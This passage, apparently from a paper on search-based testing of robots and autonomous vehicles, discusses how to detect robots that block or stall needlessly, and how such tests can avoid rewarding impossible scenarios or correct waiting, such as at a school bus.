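A search guided by distance to obstacles is unlikely to target robots that stop for no good reason, because a robot that stands still rarely hits anything. Of the twelve searches, only MORLOT had a requirement to arrive in time. ANYmal's timeouts and the drone flights that ran out of time were by-products of searches for small distances. The practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues also gave blocking a lower priority than collisions, which may partly explain the lack of research.

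A search can score each test by the longest time the robot goes without progress towards its goal, as long as the goal is reachable. Otherwise, the search can maximise the score by blocking every route, which doesn't reveal a fault in the robot. AmbieGen's route planner can check that a path exists before the simulation starts. If the test includes moving people, the tester would also have to check that a gap stays open long enough for the robot to get through.

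Standing still may be the right decision, as when a car waits 40 seconds for children to board a school bus. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a feature meant to stop them from blocking other vehicles, so developers who test only for blocking could make this failure more likely. A tester can avoid this by timing the wait only from the moment the car is free to go, for example when the stop arm has folded in or an officer has waved the car on. The same scenario can then reveal cars that leave too early or never leave.
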